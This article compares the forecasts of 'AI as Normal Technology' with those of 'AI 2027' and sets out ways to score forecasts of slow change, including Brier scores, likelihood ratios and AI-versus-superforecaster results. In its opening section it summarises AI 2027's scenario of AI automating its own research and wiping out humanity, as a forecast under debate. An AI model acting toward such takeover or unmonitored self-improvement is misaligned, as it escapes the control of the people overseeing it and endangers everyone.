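# Scoring slow-diffusion and normal-technology forecasts of AI against 2025 and 2026

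## What the slow-diffusion forecasts claim

Slow-diffusion forecasts are predictions that the economic and social effects of artificial intelligence (AI) will arrive much later than its capabilities, because people and organisations need time to adopt the technology and rearrange their work around it. The best-known example is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published on April 15, 2025. Twelve days earlier, a small group of forecasters had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and overtakes humanity within about three years. The two works became the standard statements of the slow and fast views. Enough time has now passed to compare their claims about the near future with events.

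### The fast story

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote *AI 2027* with the forecaster Eli Lifland and three others. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which puts its AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) to work on AI research before anything else. In 2025 the agents are clumsy and expensive. By March 2027 they program better than any human, by the autumn they do research better than any human, and around the end of that year the company has superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best people at every mental task. Progress is fast partly because the company has so many AI researchers. *Lab vs. Life*, a Second Thoughts commentary that compares the two works, notes that they watch training experiments closely enough to stop the weak ones early and free computing power for the promising ones. China steals the technology and races to catch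 up. The story then has two possible endings, one in which the AI wipes out humanity in 2030 and another in which a slowdown keeps it under control, with a handful of people holding enormous power. Kokotajlo and his co-authors meant the scenario as a prediction, not advice. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for the breakthrough, though their midpoint estimates were somewhat later.

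In this story, recursive self-improvement drives progress. AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. If each round also shortens the next, progress accelerates without any human working faster.

A system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a given success rate, such as 50% or 80%, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds on about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours. Kokotajlo and his colleagues extrapolated this measure to estimate how soon AI would automate programming. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust inferring economic effects from test scores in this way, and most of their essay explains why.

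### What "normal" means

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they do not mean trivial. They argued against the tendency of both enthusiasts and pessimists to treat AI as something like a separate species that follows its own course.

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes present AI as a tool, and says people gain little by thinking of it as a humanlike intelligence. It predicts that AI will remain a tool for the foreseeable future and that its large effects will take decades. It recommends that governments treat AI as a tool, by reducing uncertainty and building resilience (a society's ability to absorb shocks and recover), and avoid drastic measures designed for a superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual concept of superintelligence is incoherent. They also distinguish intelligence from power. Modern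 humans control their surroundings far better than their distant ancestors did with nearly the same genes. To Narayanan and Kapoor, this suggests that the control comes mostly from tools and institutions, and that people can limit what an AI is able to do however intelligent it becomes.

The forecast is harder to check because it mixes prediction with prescription. Some of the slowness it predicts is slowness its authors hope people will choose.

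### Four stages and their speed limits

The prediction rests on a distinction between four stages. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns a method into a usable product. Adoption is when a person or firm decides to use it, and diffusion is the wider change in work processes, organisations, laws and norms that lets an economy benefit. In a slide deck also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan assigns each stage a different measure: benchmarks for invention, studies of how much a product helps its users for innovation, surveys for adoption, and economic indicators for diffusion. Under this scheme, a record benchmark score is evidence about invention only.

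Each stage has a bottleneck, a step that limits the speed of the whole process even if the other steps get faster. Narayanan's slides identify the bottleneck for invention as herding, the tendency of researchers to crowd around the same ideas. The bottleneck for innovation is the capability-reliability gap, the difference between what a system can do at least sometimes and what it does dependably. Around December 2024, Kapoor and Narayanan illustrated this gap in the newsletter now called *AI as Normal Technology* with a food-delivery app that works only 80% of the time and so would still need a human involved. They added that the methods for raising reliability often depend on the application and differ from the methods for raising capability, so a more capable model does not automatically lead to a dependable product. Exam results mislead for a related reason. GPT-4 reportedly scored in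 the top tenth of candidates on the American bar exam, but lawyers' daily work is different from answering exam questions.

People adopt a tool only as fast as they learn new habits and come to trust it. The essay notes that 40% of American adults in an August 2024 survey had used generative AI, but that this use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous, because people are more cautious. A tool from the health-software company Epic for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's own validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Diffusion is even slower than adoption and harder to predict, because it requires many parties to change together. Narayanan and Kapoor's preferred example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone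 can see the harm from the delay.

The stages also form a loop, which is more important to the argument than the list of obstacles. If AI has already learned most of what the internet can teach it, further progress in many fields depends on experience of real use, which has to wait for adoption. Second Thoughts contrasts AlphaZero, a game-playing program that surpassed every human chess player within hours by playing against itself on a computer, with self-driving cars, which took two decades to learn from the road. Learning about drugs or economic policy requires experiments on people, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that societies will, or should, allow those to multiply at the speed of software.

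Their historical example is the electrification of factories. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, traces the change from 1880 to 1930. At first, a steam engine or water wheel turned a long shaft, and belts carried the motion to the machines, which had to stand where the belts could reach them. Some owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts. The bigger gain came once each machine had its own motor, because the owner could then arrange the floor to suit the work. Electricity did save energy, but Devine considers the rise in output per unit of capital and labour more important. Workable motors existed long before most factories had the layout or the managers to take advantage of them.

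A central question in the dispute is how far the analogy applies to AI. Second Thoughts outlines two replies that someone who expects rapid change could make without assuming that the average firm will adapt faster. A sufficiently flexible AI might fit into existing jobs, whereas earlier machines required jobs to change around them. A few quick adopters, such as start-ups or lightly regulated countries, might also outcompete everyone who waits.

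### What Narayanan and Kapoor committed themselves to

The essay makes few firm commitments for its length of some 15,000 words. The central one is that transformative economic and social effects will come over decades. The authors gave no end date and no intermediate level of growth or employment. They said they were describing what they saw as the median outcome and had not tried to put probabilities on it. A median implies an even chance that events move faster, and they did not say how much of that chance they would give to a world as fast as *AI 2027*. They also described the essay as the statement of a worldview, with a detailed defence to follow.

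"AI as Normal Technology" includes predictions intended to help show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology. The sharpest are that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The paper's reasoning is that chess rewards raw computation almost without limit, while elections involve a large amount of chance that limits how accurate any forecaster can be, and good human forecasters are already close to that limit. If an AI clearly beat them, it would also be evidence against the paper's broader claim that few real tasks resemble chess.

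Another prediction is that a growing share of human jobs will consist of specifying what AI systems should do and keeping them under control. Market forces would drive most of this change, because poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be worth running. In his slides, Narayanan also expected generative AI to eventually mediate most knowledge work, much as the internet does now. He expected its consequences to resemble the internet's too. Generative AI would have a small effect on productivity, ruin some professions and assist the vast majority of jobs, and the whole process would take several decades.

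Two earlier statements help clarify "decades". Around December 2024, Kapoor and Narayanan thought it might take ten years or more to build products that made full use of the AI capabilities of that time, even if the models stopped improving. In a set of predictions for 2025 from the Mozilla Foundation's fellows, Kapoor expected the gap between AI's potential and its practical use to define the year, and wrote that closing it might take decades rather than years.

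### How the thesis changed between 2025 and 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) first restated the thesis on September 9, 2025, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They reduced it to a core causal picture in which a long chain of events separates a gain in capability from its effect on society, benefits and harms arise from deploying AI rather than developing it, and people can intervene at many points along the chain. They wrote that anyone who accepts this picture already subscribes to the thesis, whatever specific effects AI turns out to have. They called it a very weak claim, almost a tautology to many readers.

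That is partly a retreat, because the causal core is much harder to refute than a forecast about elections. But the guide also made clear that the slow timeline does not depend on AI progress stalling, which readers had often misunderstood. The essay had gained readers because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people that August. Its authors found this strange, since they expected impacts to be gradual even while capabilities advanced rapidly. On their view, neither a weak release nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind much.

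The guide also contains one of their few dated predictions. When the *AI 2027* group asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they answered in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that it would look pretty much like 2025. They declined to write the same kind of scenario for 2035 or 2045 because they thought human and political choices could still produce very different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*. They saw no coherent middle position between the two accounts and concluded that if they were wrong, they would probably be completely wrong.

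Narayanan and Kapoor argued in the guide that AI researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, and that it would not lead to superintelligence in any case. They thought the limits that mattered were outside the AI system, in the work of building and deploying it, so a system could not remove them by improving its own design. They meant the framework to hold even if AI could improve itself.

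Two months later, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025), a joint piece in *Asterisk Magazine*, listed points on which the two camps agreed. According to a machine-written abstract, AI systems will still fail at routine real-world tasks and remain unfit for settings that demand high assurance through at least 2029, while their economic effect grows to rival that of the internet. The forecasts may well be more hedged in the original. The abstract also lists preventing unmonitored recursive self-improvement among the shared recommendations.

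In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan narrowed the scope of the diffusion argument. The journalist Derek Thompson had accepted their account of the labour market but rejected their account of AI's dangers, and they replied that the two rest on different premises. Slow organisational change delays the effects on jobs, but it does not delay attackers, who can misuse a new capability without retraining a workforce or rewriting a procurement rule. Kapoor and Narayanan's case against restrictive laws on misuse depends instead on the balance between attack and defence, and on whether governments invest in resilience. A sudden rise in AI-assisted crime would therefore be relevant to their case against those laws, but would not count against their forecast about jobs.

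The wording changed most noticeably in July. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct and useful "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, such as recursive self-improvement. Ten months earlier, he and Kapoor had said the framework would survive self-improvement, but he now treated it as the kind of event that might make future impacts look unlike past ones. Critics disagree about whether this condition is a fair statement of scope or an escape clause. The rest of the talk largely kept the older position. Narayanan took recursive self-improvement seriously but was not very worried about it, because he thought no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, though he still expected jobs to change radically. He added that the question had become practical,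 because people who think AI will replace them within a few years have reason to get rich quickly, while people who think it will amplify them have reason to build skills.

On November 10, 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani founded the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), a non-profit research organisation. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) sets out the lab's worldview in four theses: AI is a transformative general-purpose technology; the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of transformation more than progress in capabilities will; existing institutions provide stability but need serious reform; and society should defend itself against AI's risks in many ways, with resilience at the centre. None of the theses gives a timeframe in years.

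The first item on the new organisation's research agenda is how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, which the April 2025 essay barely discussed. Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also see a widening gap between tasks whose results a computer can check and open-ended tasks, and they found early evidence that AI agents could not yet conduct open-ended AI research. The causal claim did not change over the nineteen months, but the treatment of self-improvement went from near silence to a denial that it would matter much, and then to a programme for detecting it.

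### Other slow forecasters

The people usually grouped with Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to take a gradual course, but for different reasons and with different outcomes.

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, forecasts the smallest economic gains. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he calculated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the part of output growth not explained by more labour or capital, by no more than 0.66% over ten years.

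The economist Tyler Cowen allows for considerably more growth from AI than Acemoglu does. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) reproduces a keynote description according to which human bottlenecks will limit AI to raising annual growth from about 2% to about 2.5%. Over twenty years, that would make an economy roughly a tenth larger than it would otherwise have been. The increase is also several times Acemoglu's figure, even allowing for the difference between growth in output and growth in productivity. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a July talk at Google DeepMind, Cowen (2026) said that strong AI will need less time to spread than the 40 years the United States took to distribute electricity well, but that people who expect the whole change within a year or two are very wrong. He thought that one employee with AI agents could probably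 already do the work of a whole think tank, but that rebuilding every human institution around such possibilities would take time. He expects this process to upend many elite careers over 20 to 25 years without mass unemployment.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded the company Mechanize after working at the research institute Epoch AI, expect the technology itself to take a long time to develop. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2025, Erdil guessed that AI able to replace a remote worker completely would arrive around 2045, and Besiroglu leaned towards a somewhat earlier date. They see no reason for its effects to be modest after that. Their 2023 paper *Explosive growth from AI automation* argued that AI capable of substituting broadly for human labour could plausibly speed up world economic growth about tenfold, but that no one should be highly confident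 of this.

"Slow" can mean late capabilities, late adoption or small effects, and a forecaster can believe in any one of these without the others, so different evidence would refute each position. AI that could fully replace remote workers in 2028 would refute Erdil's timeline, while Narayanan and Kapoor could accept it and wait to see what firms did with it. World economic growth of about 30% a year in the 2040s, ten times the recent rate of roughly 3%, would refute Acemoglu's and Cowen's reasoning but roughly match what Erdil and Besiroglu had in mind. Narayanan and Kapoor also differ from their supposed allies on the size of the effects. The Narayanan and Kapoor guide places their expectations for labour at the more aggressive end of the range among economists who study the question.

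### The claims in checkable form

The table sets out the main claims by subject. Quotation marks show the forecasters' own words, and the rest is paraphrase.

| Subject | Author and date | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Narayanan and Kapoor, April 2025, repeated September 2025; Erdil, April 2025 | Narayanan and Kapoor: AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Erdil: AI replaces remote workers completely around 2045. |
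| Reliability | Kapoor and Narayanan, about December 2024; Kapoor and co-authors, November 2025 | Kapoor and Narayanan: it might take "a decade or more" to build products that fully use the capabilities of late 2024, partly because those capabilities are unreliable. Joint piece, by its machine-written abstract: AI still fails at routine tasks through at least 2029. |
| Adoption | Narayanan and Kapoor, April 2025; Cowen, July 2026 | Narayanan and Kapoor: transformative impacts "will be slow (on the timescale of decades)". Cowen: less than the 40 years of electricity, but "not just a year or two". |
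| Productivity and jobs | Acemoglu, 2024; Cowen, in New Savanna, June 2026; Narayanan, July 2026 | Acemoglu: at most 0.66% more total factor productivity over ten years. Cowen: annual growth rises from about 2% to about 2.5%, without mass unemployment. Narayanan: no laboratory milestone "will suddenly put us all out of work". |
| Lab use | Narayanan and Kapoor, September 2025; Kapoor and colleagues, November 2026 | Narayanan and Kapoor: AI researchers are "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement, which would not produce superintelligence anyway. Kapoor and colleagues: agents cannot yet conduct open-ended AI research. |
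| Regulation | Narayanan and Kapoor, April 2025; Kapoor and Narayanan, May 2026 | Narayanan and Kapoor: keeping control of AI "does not require drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs". Kapoor and Narayanan: policymakers will either invest heavily in resilience or "be forced to take extraordinary actions". |

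## How a forecast of slow change can be scored

Most of the claims in the table above are worded too loosely to grade, including Narayanan and Kapoor's central forecast that transformative economic and social effects will take decades. Scoring that forecast requires turning it into a narrower question, and each choice made in narrowing it can favour one side.

### From a sentence to a question

Scoring the economic half of the forecast first requires a quantity that would look different if the forecast were false. Benchmark scores don't meet this requirement, because Narayanan and Kapoor also expect capabilities to improve quickly. Output per hour worked in the United States is a fair choice, since Narayanan looks to economic indicators for evidence of diffusion. If firms were already reorganising around AI and gaining a lot from it, output per hour should be rising unusually fast.

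The date and the threshold come next. Nobody can check a claim about decades in 2026, but such a claim has consequences for single years, and one of them is that 2026 should bring no surge in productivity. For illustration, let a surge mean growth of at least 4% over 2025, which is more than the US economy manages in most years. The scorer then names a source. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the government agency that measures US productivity, revises its figures after publishing them, so the question has to specify which version counts. The result is something a stranger could settle:

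> Will output per hour in the US nonfarm business sector be at least 4% higher in 2026 than in 2025, according to the first annual figure the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes?

The last step is to record each camp's probability of a yes before the figure comes out. Otherwise, if output per hour rises by 3%, one camp can say that the surge has begun and the other that nothing unusual has happened.

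Small differences in a question's wording can shift forecasts by decades. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe a survey of AI researchers about two similar-sounding milestones. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A scorer who relies on workers' own estimates could also resolve a question about productivity the wrong way. In a trial that the review describes, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them 20% faster when they had become 19% slower.

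The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* is a good example of stating expectations in advance. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the institute asked 69 economists, along with AI experts and others, to forecast economic indicators for 2030 and 2050. It also asked for forecasts that assumed a rapid scenario, in which, by 2030, AI outperforms all software engineers and acts at the level of a highly competent chief executive. The economists gave this scenario a 14% chance. Their median forecast for annual economic growth was 3.5% in this scenario and 2.5% with no assumption about AI.

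These economists expect even astonishing AI to add about one percentage point to economic growth, and an ordinary boom or recession can easily hide an effect of that size. This makes it hard to infer the speed of AI progress from growth. A single year's growth can clearly distinguish between the forecasts only if one camp expects growth to be explosive.

A yes to the productivity question would not prove that AI was responsible, since output per hour can also jump when firms cut staff in a recession, and a no would leave the social half of the forecast untested. Narayanan discussed this kind of problem in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 dialogue with Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who takes the possibility of fast change much more seriously than he does. He complained that forecasters concentrate on very narrow yes-or-no questions.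 He admitted that his own claim, that the outside world limits the speed of AI development, was too imprecise for Metaculus, a website where people forecast questions with exact resolution rules, but he still considered it testable. He proposed gathering many indicators for each worldview and letting people judge which worldview fits better.

His method covers more of what the forecast means, but it depends on fair judges. Five months later, he and Kapoor observed in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that each camp seemed to grow more certain of its own reading as evidence about the speed of diffusion came in. Narrow questions with fixed thresholds protect against this, which is a good reason to include some even in a broad assessment.

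### The Brier score and its limits

The standard measure of a forecaster's accuracy is the Brier score. For each yes-or-no question, take the probability the forecaster gave to yes, subtract the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) and square the result. The score is the average over all the questions:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25.

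The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports forecasts from a 2022 tournament. Superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in such tournaments, gave a 9.3% probability to the result that AI systems went on to achieve on MATH, a mathematics benchmark. Subject experts gave it 21.4%. If this is treated as a yes-or-no question that resolved yes, the superforecasters score (0.093 − 1)², or about 0.82, and the experts about 0.62. Over MATH and two other language-model benchmarks, the two groups average about 0.77 and 0.50, so both would have done better by answering 50% each time. These three surprising results, out of 38 resolved questions, are weak evidence of either group's overall accuracy.

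Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for their forecast. A scorer could supply probabilities for them, but that choice would determine the score. If 2026 passes without a productivity surge, a forecaster who gave that outcome 95% scores 0.0025 and one who gave it 60% scores 0.16, and their essay is compatible with either probability.

The slow camp's statement that it was describing the median outcome does not help in scoring its forecast. A median with a date attached is a 50% forecast, which gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. The same is true of the fast camp's medians. In the joint *Asterisk* essay of November 2025, which Kapoor and Narayanan wrote with three *AI 2027* authors and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, Daniel Kokotajlo's median year was 2030 for "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything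 the best humans can, only faster and more cheaply. Grading him on this with a Brier score would require the other probabilities in his forecast, such as the chance he gave to 2027. Scorers can still use dated milestones to compute a pace multiplier, which is the actual speed of progress divided by the predicted speed, but the slow camp published few such milestones.

### Likelihood ratios

When forecasters have not given probabilities, a scorer can still ask which view made an event less surprising. The likelihood ratio expresses this as a number:

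Likelihood ratio = probability of the observation under the slow view ÷ its probability under the fast view

The probabilities in these examples are invented. Suppose the probability of "no productivity surge in 2026" is 0.7 on the slow view and 0.3 on the fast view. If no surge comes, the ratio is 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3. By Bayes' rule, a reader should multiply their prior odds on the slow view by this number. Someone who was undecided, with odds of 1 to 1, ends up at 2.3 to 1, or a 70% probability. Someone who began by giving the slow view only 20% ends up at about 37%. Both have moved towards the slow view, but the second reader still thinks the fast view is more likely.

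Suppose both views give a quiet year a probability of 0.9. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so a quiet year gives no reason to shift toward either view. Both camps can truthfully say they predicted it, but even a long list of such successes wouldn't show that one forecaster is better than the other.

The slow and fast views probably make similar forecasts for 2026, because *AI 2027* predicts dramatic effects only around the time AI fully automates AI research. If a quiet 2026 has a probability of 0.95 under the slow view and 0.85 under the fast view, a quiet year has a likelihood ratio of about 1.12, which raises an undecided reader's confidence in the slow view from 50% to 53%. A surge has a ratio of 0.05 ÷ 0.15, or one third, which lowers the same reader's confidence from 50% to 25%.

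This is why early evidence can hurt a slow forecast more than it can help. The twenty months since April 2025 are only a twelfth of two decades, so they cannot confirm that a change takes decades, but a rapid transformation within them would have counted heavily against the forecast. On the invented numbers, about ten quiet years would cancel out one surge.

That calculation unrealistically assumes that the years are independent and the probabilities never change. Under the fast view, a quiet year becomes less likely the longer it comes after the predicted automation of AI research, so a quiet 2032 would be much stronger evidence against that view than a quiet 2026. A scorer also cannot multiply the ratios for productivity, economic growth and wages in the same year, because the three move together and multiplying them would count much of the same evidence three times.

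### What both camps expect

The *Asterisk* essay makes it possible to say which observations have a ratio near 1. It grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025 at which Kapoor, Carlini and Thomas Larsen, one of the authors of *AI 2027*, looked for strongly held disagreements about the near term. They found none, to their own surprise. The essay lists these shared expectations:

| Observation | What both camps expected |
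|---|---|
| AI matches or beats experts on nearly all current benchmarks | Possible by 2027 or 2028 |
| Industries hand tasks over to AI gradually | Yes, until strong AGI |
| AI automates part of AI research | Research speeds up, but not dramatically, because another step becomes the bottleneck |
| AI cannot reliably book a flight on an ordinary website | Not very surprising, even at the end of 2029 |
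| Humans still do most jobs and strong AGI has not arrived in early 2029 | Probable, though only barely so for the authors of *AI 2027* |
| AI becomes at least as important as the internet | Yes |

None of these would help much in telling the two views apart. Kapoor and his co-authors allowed for failure at flight booking through 2029 but did not firmly predict it, so a dependable booking agent in 2027 would not prove them wrong.

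The forecasts that both camps share can still be wrong. Both expected that AIs in early 2029 would be unable to discover new science independently. If an AI did so before then, both camps would have predicted progress that was too slow. How much the result favored one camp over the other would depend on how unlikely each had thought it.

The strongest disagreements concern later years. *AI 2027* predicted that the remaining reliability problems would probably disappear within ten years, and plausibly within five, while Kapoor and Narayanan expected them to last much longer. They also expected humans to outperform the best AIs in many jobs for at least another 50 years. They accepted one clear condition for failure. If someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the decade after the essay, the normal-technology view has "failed and/or is no longer useful".

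Narayanan had named some earlier tests in his dialogue with Cotra. She asked about a general personal assistant that worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026, could send emails and book flights, and was good enough that he would want to use it. He replied that it would "definitely be a big shift", because half a dozen barriers would have been overcome within a year or two. She also asked about AI companies giving their own systems broad authority, with AIs working at the level of team leaders and moving significant sums of money. Both agreed that this would be important evidence, and Narayanan said it would substantially change his views.

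Narayanan's commitments are valuable because he made them in advance, but they are one-sided. A working assistant by the end of 2026 would count against him, whereas the lack of one would hardly count against *AI 2027*, whose authors could imagine agents failing at such tasks until 2029. "Good enough to want to use" would also need a threshold, perhaps a success rate on a fixed set of errands.

The essay ended by calling for measurements that could distinguish the two futures before they arrive. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) proposed one approach in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. They argued that benchmarks can overstate or understate what AI does in use, because they tend to use short, cheap tasks that a computer can grade. Their project, CRUX, gives AI systems long, messy real-world tasks, and people then study a small number of attempts closely.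 This is more realistic but somewhat less precise, and two readers may disagree about what a handful of attempts shows.

Testing the argument about diffusion also requires better measures of capability. While agents are unreliable, that alone is enough to explain small economic effects, so those effects don't show whether institutions would slow down a reliable agent. In the guide published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that their claims about barriers outside the technology would face a much harder test once agents crossed the capability thresholds for large effects. Slow change after that point would support their explanation far more strongly than slow change before it.

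### Diffusion speed as a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's forecast. Sarma and colleagues identify three behind the disagreement over artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI able to do most economically valuable work at human level or better. The first is whether larger versions of present systems will be enough to reach AGI, the second is how quickly capabilities would improve after that, and the third is how quickly AGI would transform the economy. They treat the third separately because a person can expect AGI soon and still expect its effects to spread slowly.

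The review gives much the same two arguments for rapid diffusion as Second Thoughts, that AI is flexible and that competitors create pressure to adopt it. It adds that a sufficiently capable system might solve the problems of its own deployment. The opposing case is that diffusion would be slowed by regulation, legal liability, the need for robots and other physical equipment, and resistance from workers and the public.

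Sarma and colleagues doubt that evidence can settle this crux step by step, as it might the other two. Early adoption has been fast but may be shallow. Weak productivity figures are just as ambiguous, because firms spend time and money on training and reorganisation before the gains show up in the statistics, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. A disappointing figure could therefore mean either that AI will have modest effects or that large effects are on their way. Supporters of rapid diffusion can add that today's figures are weak evidence about systems that could overcome the barriers on their own.

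This pessimism is justified for years without large productivity gains, but less justified if productivity surges. The J-curve explains why large gains might be missing at first, but not why they would appear early. A large, sustained rise in productivity that researchers could trace to AI would be hard to reconcile with a process that takes decades.

The review's indicators of diffusion include how deeply firms adopt AI after their first pilot projects, how much it helps workers of different skill levels, and national productivity statistics, but it sets no thresholds for them. Sarma and colleagues are wary of trip wires because AI has already passed several milestones that once seemed remarkable without much change in policy. That may be sensible advice for governments, but without thresholds the indicators can't show that a forecast was wrong. They do suggest two points at which people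 with long timelines should reconsider: when AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, and when it has substantially automated more than half of AI research. Both concern capability and work inside the labs, so neither would show how fast the rest of the economy was changing.

Since no forecast of AGI's arrival has yet come true, the review recommends tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, so that forecasters can build a track record. It warns that skill at these questions may not carry over to longer-range ones. Repeating a long-range question is another way to hold forecasters to account. In June 2026, a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public again answered a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040, for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The answers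 record who changed their mind and when, but they cannot show who is right before 2040.

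## Capability forecasts of both camps against the record

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI capabilities to grow quickly, so a record benchmark score does not contradict their view. They made an exception for two skills. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they predicted that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)". This prediction applies particularly to teams of humans, and especially to those using "simple automated tools". They made the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

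Neither prediction has a date. The two authors also admitted that they did not know how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience in persuasion or poor calibration in forecasting. (Well-calibrated forecasters find that the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.) The wording still makes clear what would refute the predictions. AI would have to beat skilled people, preferably working together, by a clear margin, and a tie would not be enough. In persuasion, it would also have to get people to do something that harms them.

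### Forecasting

The best-known comparison is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Each round has 500 questions. Half are "dataset questions", which software generates from records such as economic statistics, share prices and counts of armed conflict. The other half are "market questions", which come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events. A group of 39 superforecasters answered one round in July 2024. Newer AI systems answer newer questions, so the institute adjusts the Brier scores for question difficulty before it compares the systems with the superforecasters.

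In the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the superforecasters still led the best model by 0.017 Brier points, or about a year of AI progress. The institute extrapolated that the models would match them in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

AI systems seem to have matched superforecasters a few months earlier than forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) lists systems from the start-up Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind whose accuracy is statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. Cassi's system splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news on each and combines the forecasts of several models. It ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI had done before.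 In preliminary results, 17 systems ranked above them on dataset questions. The institute considered the overall results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead, and warned that the comparison becomes less reliable over time because the superforecasters last made forecasts in 2024.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected within days. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, although research has found that teams consistently beat individuals. This matters for grading the essay, which specified teams. Good Judgment also complained that some market questions had little to do with world affairs, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup.

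Its third objection was that the models might be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market's price for each market question, and one older model's answers correlated with those prices at 0.994. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) tested 527 sets of forecasts against the prices their makers had seen. After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus found none that was demonstrably better than the price, while 442 were significantly worse. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating it. When ForecastBench's own baseline models could not see the price, they did little better than answering 50% every time, and when they could see it, they did worse than if they had repeated it. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, so copying does not explain why Cassi caught up with them. But their score on market questions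 rests on only 57 resolved questions, a small sample for judging who is ahead.

The forecasting site Metaculus runs a fairer test of the essay's claim as worded, because its human forecasters compete as a team and answer new questions each season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the latest contest between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The table shows the bots' score against the professionals, where 0 is a tie and a negative number means the professionals won.

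| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap was far too small to distinguish from chance. Individual professionals still took the top four places when Metaculus ranked people and bots together, but they held six of the top ten, down from nine the season before.

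Some people already think the bots are ahead. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes a start-up founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Alexander believed him, but founders whose bots lost money have less reason to talk about it. Research papers that claim a win over superforecasters usually test models on questions that have already resolved. Such results are doubtful, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, because information about the outcome can leak into the test. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, now considers them close. He works with an AI forecasting company, but his change of mind is consistent with the Metaculus scores.

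As of December 2026, the forecasting prediction has narrowly survived. Nobody has shown that AI clearly beats a team of trained forecasters at geopolitics. It is not yet clear whether the prediction's rationale will also survive. Narayanan and Kapoor thought good forecasters were already near the limit that chance sets on anyone's accuracy. If so, the bots' scores should level off around zero. If people were merely the best forecasters available until now, the bots should overtake them. The climb from −20 to almost 0 fits both explanations, but the next few seasons should show which is right. The Forecasting Research Institute also planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would replace the 2024 baseline.

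### Persuasion

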